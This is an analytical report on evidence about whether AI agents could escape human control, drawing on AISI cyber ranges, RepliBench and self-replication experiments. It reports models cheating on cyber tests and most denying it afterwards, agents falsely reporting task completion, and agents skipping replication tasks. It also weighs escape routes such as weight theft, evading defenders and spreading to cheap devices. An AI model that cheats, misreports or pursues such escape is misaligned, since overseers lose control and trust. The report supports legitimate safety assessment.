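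One question was about the personality traits that language models display and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPUs for experiments and full web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

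The agent did all the engineering. It searched the literature, repaired servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

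The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They had liked the agent's first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but the agent dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. It had planned 42 hours of exploration for the question about traits but settled on an approach after five. For the question about tables, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

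The agent's own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than starting again with a different approach. Both final papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, and the conference could have rejected them without review for that alone.

The original papers took months of work, so a person with only six days might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, and that the reviewers objected to its choices and reasoning, not to the number of experiments. That is a good reason to doubt that more time would have helped, but nobody tested how a person would do under the same limits.

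The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of its organisers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, reproduced most of the failures on one of the questions. This makes it less likely that a fault in the first scaffold caused them, but two questions are a small sample.

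OpenAI's September report on its own researchers covers many more tasks, most of them presumably better defined. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier estimated the task lengths and judged the outcomes, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear.

OpenAI put the success rate on tasks of this length at 35% in October. If people still intervened in over half of the successes, agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks without help. They might have completed a few more alone, since some interventions weren't needed for success. METR's agents get no such help, so the gap in performance between them and OpenAI's agents is larger than the gap in success rates.

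### Failures with nobody to correct them

In most of the failures in these studies, agents stopped too early, corrupted information without noticing, misjudged the quality of their work or made mistakes when using an interface. A human supervisor can often correct these failures. An agent outside human control would have to deal with them by itself, and some would hinder it much more than others.

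Stopping early is the easiest weakness to fix. One research agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it. For the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kirgis and colleagues added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. GPT-5.6 Sol then spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. Overspending is the more serious weakness for an agent that has to pay for its own computers, because running out of money could end the attempt.

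Mistakes in using a graphical interface would matter only in some stages. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up window on a hotel booking page kept moving, and the agent clicked where the close button had been in its last screenshot. An agent installing software on a server can avoid such problems by typing commands. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work in OSWorld 2.0 through code, files and programming interfaces. These mistakes would be a greater obstacle where a company requires customers to use a web page or a camera, as is the case for many identity checks.

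Agents that run into obstacles may also attract attention. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 runs. Another agent saw that its computer had 398 megabytes of storage left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. A full disk on someone else's computer is likely to prompt an administrator to investigate.

Silent corruption probably wouldn't damage the agent's weights, because an ordinary program can copy them exactly without a language model rewriting them. Judging by the editing results, the agent's Python programs would be fairly safe too. Its plans and notes would be at greater risk, because the agent has to rely on them when a task outlasts its context window. If it wrote down a wrong address or missed a change in its circumstances, it could repeat the error in every later step.

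An agent could limit silent corruption by adding to its notes without rewriting them, which is much easier than the edits Laban and colleagues tested. It could also have another agent check its work. In the research study, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. So although silent corruption would make a long escape less reliable, it is not a dependable safeguard against one.

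Poor judgement is harder to fix, since the research agent didn't change course even after accurate criticism. It would do little harm when an agent installs a program, which either runs or doesn't, but would be much more dangerous when the agent is trying to stay undetected. Defenders don't give the agent feedback, and the first clear sign of a mistake may be that they have shut it down. An agent that missed chat messages about new spending rules could also miss signs that someone had noticed it.

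The reviewers were looking for new and publishable research, but an agent trying to escape could copy itself or hide with methods that people had already worked out. The two rejections are some evidence that current agents would struggle to invent a way around an unfamiliar defence. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could carry out a plan that already works.

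## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

An agent trying to escape would probably have to break into protected computers, either to reach a model's weights or to take over machines that could run a copy. Since 2023, AISI has tested how well models attack computer systems. In April 2026, the best model finished an attack on an undefended simulated network in three of ten attempts. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected network in every attempt that ran to the end.

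### From puzzles to networks

Many of AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the agent must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

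Capture-the-flag puzzles test one skill at a time, but an attack on a company usually passes through many computers, and the attacker must use what they gained on one to reach the next. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose weaknesses form a chain. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, presents these ranges as an attempt to overcome the limits of capture-the-flag tests.

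In a range, an agent that can't complete one step never reaches the steps that depend on it. It also has to remember what it has found over many hours of work. GPT-5.5's results show how much harder this is than solving puzzles. AISI has six puzzles that it expects to take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on the amount of text the model could use. GPT-5.5 finished a range called The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts.

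The chain also makes failures harder to interpret. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026 because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the industrial equipment. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether the model is bad at attacking the equipment itself.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI allowed each of the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt using all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models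 now match frontier cyber performance*.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts in April. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three successful attempts account for 96 steps, so the seven failed ones must have averaged about 18. If every step had the same risk of failure, a model that finishes three times in ten would have about a 96% chance of completing each step, and its failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed attempts got further than that, so the hardest steps were probably late in the chain, though seven failures are too few to be sure.

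Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps and never finished. METR's curve for that model would predict about 42% success on a 20-hour software task. If its ten attempts had been independent, each with a 42% chance of success, all ten would have failed less than 1% of the time. But all ten were on the same network, so the failures may show only that this network contained something the model couldn't do. Either way, the model's long time horizon on software tasks did not predict its performance here well.

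In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. AISI points out that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model, so a test of an early version may be out of date by the time the company releases the model.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with about 26% to 88%. The newer checkpoint's higher score on The Last Ones could therefore be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later reported three.

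The Decoder reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had come close to completing the whole simulation. AISI's test was becoming too easy to measure the most capable models, as METR's task suite had. The simulated network was also undefended, so it was never a good model of a well-protected company.

### Cheating on cyber tasks

The scores also depend on whether the models followed the rules. In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its cyber tests, which it defines as using an action that is out of scope or explicitly banned as a shortcut to the goal. All five models it tested had cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the share of runs in which each did so, out of 475 runs per model:

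| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models searched the web for answers, got around the restrictions of the test environment or examined the software that ran the test. Most did not admit wrongdoing when AISI asked them afterwards. An agent's own account is therefore unreliable, and evaluators have to check the record of what it did.

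An automatic scorer that checks only the flag can't distinguish legitimate successes from those achieved by cheating. If it accepted every run in which GPT-5.4 cheated, the model's success rate could be up to 14 percentage points too high. The error would probably be smaller, since some attempts to cheat fail. Counting all of those runs as failures would make the rate too low, as with METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

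Even modest cheating can change a ranking. On the expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. This 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 3.6-point gap between their cheating rates in the study. If the two models cheated about as often on these puzzles, their ranking could depend on how the runs in which they cheated were scored.

Cheating on this scale can't easily explain the largest changes on the ranges. A rate of about 8% would account for roughly one of Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones, but its newer checkpoint finished six. The rate could be higher on the ranges, though, because runs there are longer than puzzles and give an agent more opportunities to take a shortcut.

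The study did not cover GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test in September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models do not necessarily cheat less.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate parts for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run automated protection.

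The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a route to the goal. Zero Energy has no planted route, so the agents had to find unintended weaknesses. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to obtain a credential that would give them administrative control of the research systems, and gave them no hints.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time.

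| Range | Results published | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 |
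| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for each attempt at the easier ranges. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines reported that fastest time, rounded to five hours, as the time the model needed.

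GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so if the runs are independent, its true success rate on Zero Energy is very probably above 78%. We can't infer how often it would succeed on other networks, even from many more runs on this one, because Zero Energy is a single network with its own weaknesses. We also can't convert the result into a time horizon, because the five months are how long AISI needed to build the network, not how long an expert would need to break into it.

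Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI was also surprised that the models solved it by forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to test those hypotheses and building their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

This weakens the case for one conclusion that the two rejected research papers seemed to support, which is that agents would struggle to invent a way around an unfamiliar defence. The Astra models are newer than the agent that wrote those papers, and attacking a network gives much clearer feedback than doing research. Each attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a model that is poor at judging which ideas are promising can still test them one after another. This approach would be much riskier against a defence that reacts to failed attempts.

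### What made the test easier

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber attacks. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that customers need separate approval to use its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report by The Guardian. These restrictions matter a lot for whether a criminal with an ordinary account could repeat the result, but less for loss of control. A company may run a model internally without those limits, and any safeguard that runs as separate software on the company's servers would not apply to a copy on someone else's computer.

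The absence of human defenders is a more serious limitation. The range ran automated protection, but no security team or AI system watched the network or responded to the attack. The median run lasted 15 hours, long enough for a team to notice something unusual and cut off the agent's access. Whether a team would have noticed depends on how conspicuous the agent was, and with nobody watching, the agent had little reason to be careful.

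Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, suggest that avoiding detection may be a weak point. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 100% success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% in evasion, up from 51%. These were mostly small, separate challenges, and they didn't measure how long a model could go unnoticed in a real network.

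Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Its result may differ from AISI's because the two mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy lacked some of the protection a well-run network would have, because AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that didn't work well inside the simulation. One of them guards stored login details. Since the goal was to obtain a login credential, turning it off could have removed an obstacle directly in the models' way.

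The computers in the range also had only the security updates available before September 2026. If later updates fixed any of the weaknesses that the models used, an organisation that installs updates within days would have been harder to attack. Many organisations take longer, so the missing updates don't necessarily make Zero Energy less like an ordinary company.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into the outer computers first. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore don't show that either model could have got in from outside. The mistake can't fully explain their success, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

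Starting on the inside is fairly realistic for an agent escaping from an AI company, because the company may already run the agent on its own network, close to the systems that hold the weights. An escaped agent trying to take over a stranger's computers would first have to get in from outside, which Zero Energy has not measured. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version and to isolate the parts of the network more strictly.

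The goal was also narrow, because a run counted as a success once the agent had produced the right credential. Zero Energy did not test whether an agent could find a model's weights and move a very large amount of data out of the network without being stopped, which it would have to do to steal them. It also did not test whether an agent that took over computers to run on could keep its access for as long as it needed them.

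Finally, the network was small and entirely on-premises, so the models didn't have to deal with the cloud services that most organisations use to manage logins and security. On the other hand, the range had no real employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that make many real networks easier to attack. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

AISI nevertheless calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve performance. The phrase fairly describes what the models can do on this network, but it would be misleading about their chances against a real organisation, because several test conditions favoured them and a watchful security team could lower those chances considerably.

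### Does the result meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies for this rating if it can do either of two things without human help along the way. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

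AISI's researchers said their findings support the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Zero Energy fits the second condition quite well, since the agents received only a goal and worked out their own methods. It fits the phrase "from start to finish" least well, because the router mistake let the agents skip the beginning. The test provides very little evidence about the first condition, which concerns many real systems.

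### What the National Cyber Security Centre concluded

The NCSC published its own assessment on the same day as AISI's results. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, writes that the leading models' progress changes the risk for all organisations. Based on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help, Help Net Security reports. The NCSC also thinks Zero Energy was probably better protected than many real corporate networks, according to UNIAN.

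Haigh did not conclude that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, and this caution seems right. Zero Energy had no defenders. A company with weak security may also have no one watching its network, so their absence hardly weakens the result for that kind of company. For a company that monitors its network around the clock, it is the main reason to doubt that the result would apply.

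That distinction also matters for an escape. An AI company's own network should be among the better defended ones, so Zero Energy doesn't establish that an agent could steal its weights from one. An agent that already had its weights could look for much easier targets, such as computers that nobody watches closely.

The NCSC advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, install security updates within hours and monitor their systems continuously. This is urgent partly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expects some to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. An agent built on such a model could skip the first stage of an escape, since its weights would already be public.

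## Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

In AISI's cyber ranges, an agent's task ended once it controlled the network. An agent trying to escape would still have to install a working copy of a model on another computer and keep it running. AISI's benchmark RepliBench, released in April 2025, tests the abilities this requires one at a time. An Anthropic study from October 2026 tests whether a model can complete the whole sequence. One very large model did so in an easy simulation, but the model it installed on each device was much smaller and probably couldn't have continued alone.

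### The Fudan University claims

Claims that AI systems can copy themselves are older than either test. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models had made working copies of themselves without human help. In ten trials, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B 90%, according to a report by the Estonian news outlet Delfi, *Tehisintellekt suudab nüüd ennast kloonida. Eksperdid on mures*. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts on their own. The researchers concluded that AI systems could already clone themselves and might use this ability to survive.

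The test supports only a small part of that conclusion. The work consisted mostly of copying files, starting programs and correcting errors, with no deliberate obstacles. Anyone could already download both models, so the agents didn't need to steal them. If each model had ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% for Llama, and from about 55% to almost 100% for Qwen. The result does show that some models from 2024 could install a copy of themselves on a computer when nothing was set up to stop them.

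### How AISI broke the problem into parts

RepliBench covers more of the steps in an escape than the Fudan test did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its introductory post, *RepliBench*, that it adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a system could fail. AISI started from the outcome, an AI system replicating across the internet, and worked out what would have to happen first. It then repeated this for each prerequisite until it reached abilities narrow enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks in four groups. The post gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

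| Ability | Example task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud-computing account | Strong at buying computing power and handling cryptocurrency, but no success on the KYC task |
| Replicating onto new computers | Install copies across a network, each able to repeat the task | Weak |
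| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak |

AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where possible. The sign-up task, for example, includes simulated email and text-message checks. Models also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

The four abilities correspond to the first four stages of an escape. AISI treats avoiding human control as part of persistence, but in the example task for persistence, the agent follows a fixed specification, and the task description includes nobody who tries to shut the system down. Passing this task would show that a model can build such a system, which is easier than keeping one running while an administrator tries to remove it.

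AISI tested seven models. In the accompanying paper, *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues identify the best as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 when tested on the hardest variants.

Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it is a generous measure. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% requires only:

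1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

A model that fails 14 times out of 15 would meet this standard. Such a low threshold makes sense for an early warning, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts does have the ability. But meeting it is only weak evidence that an agent would succeed if it had a single attempt.

### What a failed task can prove

AISI designed the benchmark mainly to support the argument that a model probably can't replicate if it lacks any of the abilities that replication requires. A developer could use this in an inability-based safety case, an argument that a model is safe to release because it can't cause the harm in question. AISI doesn't claim that a model can replicate if it passes every task separately. Such a model might still fail to combine the tasks, and the simulated tasks are easier than the real ones.

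The argument depends on every tested ability being necessary for replication. No model passed RepliBench's know-your-customer task, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) took this to mean that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human helpers. But an agent that ran on hijacked devices, with weights that anyone can download, wouldn't need a bank account, so the failure is evidence against only some routes to replication. AISI allows for this by limiting its argument to the model of replication it is considering, but a short summary of the results could easily leave out that condition.

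The argument also requires that models fail because they can't do the task, and AISI saw several cases where this was doubtful. Some models reported completing a task without taking any action. Others identified the environment as a simulation, then refused to continue or skipped important parts of the task that seemed ethically dubious. Models also submitted incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to.

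When models avoid tasks in this way, their scores understate their ability. They needn't be planning to hide anything, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and replication tasks look harmful. AISI reported no spontaneous underperformance, but it relied on an automated monitor that searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past test runs for written reasoning about underperforming. In a few cases, models had noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Such a monitor would miss intentions that a model didn't write down.

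A company that keeps its model's weights private can preserve the model's refusals, but AISI notes that cheap, basic techniques can remove trained refusals from an open-weight model, which makes them less reassuring. If an open-weight model refuses a task, that task should probably count as untested.

The RepliBench post suggests that lack of ability, rather than lack of motive, may be the main reason models don't replicate in the wild. It cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights elsewhere to achieve a goal. But AISI observed that some models declined to do parts of a replication task they had been told to do, which is partial evidence against this view. Neither kind of evidence comes from models in ordinary use, so the post's suggestion seems too confident.

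### Scores up to summer 2025

AISI later tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time, covering all four abilities. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. AISI doesn't name the models.

These percentages are averages over ten attempts per task, so they aren't comparable with the earlier pass@10 results. A model could reach a pass@10 of 50% on every task with an average success rate of only 7%. An average of 60% is a much stronger result, though success rates can still vary widely between tasks. A model that always succeeded on 7 of the 11 tasks and never on the other 4 would average about 64%.

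In the third quarter of 2025, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the five best models did well at the stages that involved obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on that computing power and keep their access to it. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

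The scores may also understate what 2025 models could do. AISI often couldn't train the models further for a task, didn't give them as much computing time as they could have used, and didn't always build a scaffold to suit them.

AISI doesn't appear to have published any RepliBench results since then, so the scores predate Claude Mythos Preview and both Astra models. These models did far better on the cyber ranges than any AISI had seen in 2025. Installing a program and keeping it running is the kind of technical work on which METR's time horizons have grown quickly, so the weakness AISI found in the later stages has probably shrunk, though it's unclear by how much without a new test.

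### Whole sequences in 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published a test of the whole process, in which agents had to break into computers, install working copies of a model there and use the copies to attack further machines. According to Euronews (2026), the models included three versions each of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and Alibaba's Qwen, and the researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in about a year.

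Euronews reports that Palisade's study has been described as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication, though Fudan's researchers had claimed much the same 17 months earlier. Palisade's claim is stronger because its agents had to break into the other computers. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so agents running on those models presumably installed some other model. If so, they could spread AI systems without help but not copy themselves.

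The planted flaws also limit what the 81% means. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an expert objects that the test computers were much easier to attack than a real, monitored network. Experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about a model escaping on its own initiative. It hardly matters to a criminal whether the agent installs its own weights or another model's.

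Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another test of the full chain in his newsletter. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time and exploited about 53% of those. Once inside, it installed a working copy in 88% of cases, for an overall success rate of about 37%.

Breaking in was the weakest stage in that test, while RepliBench's models had most trouble after obtaining a computer. The agent Clark describes had ready-made tools for the copying steps, which may explain much of the difference. His figures therefore don't show that models have overcome the weakness AISI found, but they do suggest that this weakness may not matter much if an agent can reuse software that someone else has written.

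### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

Those tests did not establish what kind of computer a copy would need. Advanced models usually run on expensive processors in data centres, whose owners have good reason to watch for intruders. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), from the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, the Frontier Red Team, asked whether a model could run on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model spread over many such devices would have no single point where someone could switch it off.

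Three experiments each tested part of the question. In the table below, B stands for a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Question | Model | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cheap devices run a useful model? | Gemma 4 26B | 15 Android television boxes | Yes, at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Can a small model set up a model on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5 9B | Nine types of hardware | Yes, on eight |
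| Can a model complete the whole sequence? | GLM-5.2, 744B | Eight simulated Android devices | All eight reached in four of five trials, seven in the other |

In the first experiment, the researchers bought the boxes for about $55 each and connected them themselves, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The experiment therefore tested the hardware, not the model's ability to take it over. Each box ran only part of the model because none had more than four gigabytes of memory. Together, the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so they would need about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. If an owner unplugged one box, that copy of the model might stop until it found a replacement box.

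The second experiment is the best evidence that small models can adapt. Ordinary malware works only on the devices its author prepared it for, whereas Qwen3.5 9B worked out how to run a model on most of the hardware it met. Its success rate rose when copies passed notes to later ones, from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Laban and colleagues had found that models corrupt documents they edit repeatedly, but here the benefit of the notes evidently outweighed the harm from any errors in them.

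Most of the hardware was unlike a television box, however. The nine types listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* included Apple computers, a Google AI processor, an AMD data-centre processor and a PC with a powerful graphics card. Success on eight of them shows that the result holds across varied hardware, but most had far more memory than the cheap devices in Anthropic's warning.

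### What GLM-5.2 copied

The third experiment comes closest to self-replication and has drawn the most criticism. An agent started on one simulated device and had to find another, gain access to it, run a model there and repeat the process. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did this reliably in five trials, but with so few trials, its true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 28% to nearly 100%.

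GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so the researchers ran it on a separate server and never on any of the eight devices. From that server, it directed the work and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about one-ninetieth as many parameters, on each device. Critics therefore argue that the study doesn't show self-replication at all, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

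The critics are right about the experiment. Its design also made the spread depend on GLM-5.2's server, so switching that server off would have stopped it. The installed copies probably couldn't have continued, since no other open-weight model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they failed to make meaningful use of that help.

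Zhou and Freeman report that models of up to 30B parameters can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. This is an example of the problem AISI warned about, and it means that a small model's score on a benchmark such as RepliBench could make it look closer to being able to replicate itself than it is.

The simulated devices also had no password protection, which the researchers acknowledge made the break-in easy. Some real devices, such as certain cheap television boxes, leave the factory with a similarly unprotected way in. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this type. But branded Android devices have several layers of protection that the simulated ones lacked, and eight devices on one sealed network are easier to reach than boxes in separate homes. Centrum.cz points out that Anthropic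 has not publicly demonstrated a model spreading between real consumer devices.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Reuters, in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (published in The Straits Times), reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Unlike the Reuters report, the original wording allows for a delay between matching a large model and replicating on real devices.

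The forecast depends on small models closing a large gap. GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest models that Zhou and Freeman count as small. Small models often catch up with older large ones, but they may do so more slowly on long sequences of actions than on other tasks. When AISI compared open models with closed ones in 2025, the open models were about four months behind on a general index and up to eight months behind on METR's tasks. AISI suggested that open models may struggle more with long tasks. If small models have the same problem, a forecast based on their general progress would predict replication too early, because they fail at replication mainly when they have to combine steps.

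A model could match GLM-5.2 and still be too slow or too large for the devices. Even a 26B model needed all 15 television boxes. A single box would have to run a much smaller model, and models that small are further from completing the sequence. The forecast is therefore more plausible for groups of devices than for a single television box or smart oven.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models and competes with the developers of the open-weight models in its study. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* connects the warning to the debate over whether developers should release their models' weights. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to seek independent confirmation. Researchers could get it fairly simply by repeating the eight-device test with a model of 30B parameters or fewer running on the devices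 themselves.

Even if small models don't improve, an agent could take over a few powerful servers and directly run GLM-5.2, whose weights are already public. Zhou and Freeman mention this possibility, along with a model that scams people to pay for its computing. Powerful servers are usually better protected than a television box, so an agent would need abilities closer to those AISI tested in Zero Energy.

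### How much a network of small copies could do

If a small replicator appeared, it would spread slowly. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. At one doubling a week, a single copy would become about 131,000 after 17 weeks if nobody intervened and unprotected devices didn't run out.

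That is close to the largest network Anthropic considered. It estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for every 15 devices. Their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100 processors, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers. Copies this slow and scattered would be poorly suited to work that needs a fast, capable model, such as the attack on Zero Energy.

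Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Scripps News that criminals already hijack household devices and that AI lets them do so at unprecedented speed and scale. Anthropic's results support his claim about scale more than his claim about speed, at least for models that copy their own weights as they spread. An agent directing the attack from a data centre, as GLM-5.2 did, could work much faster, but defenders could stop it by finding one server.

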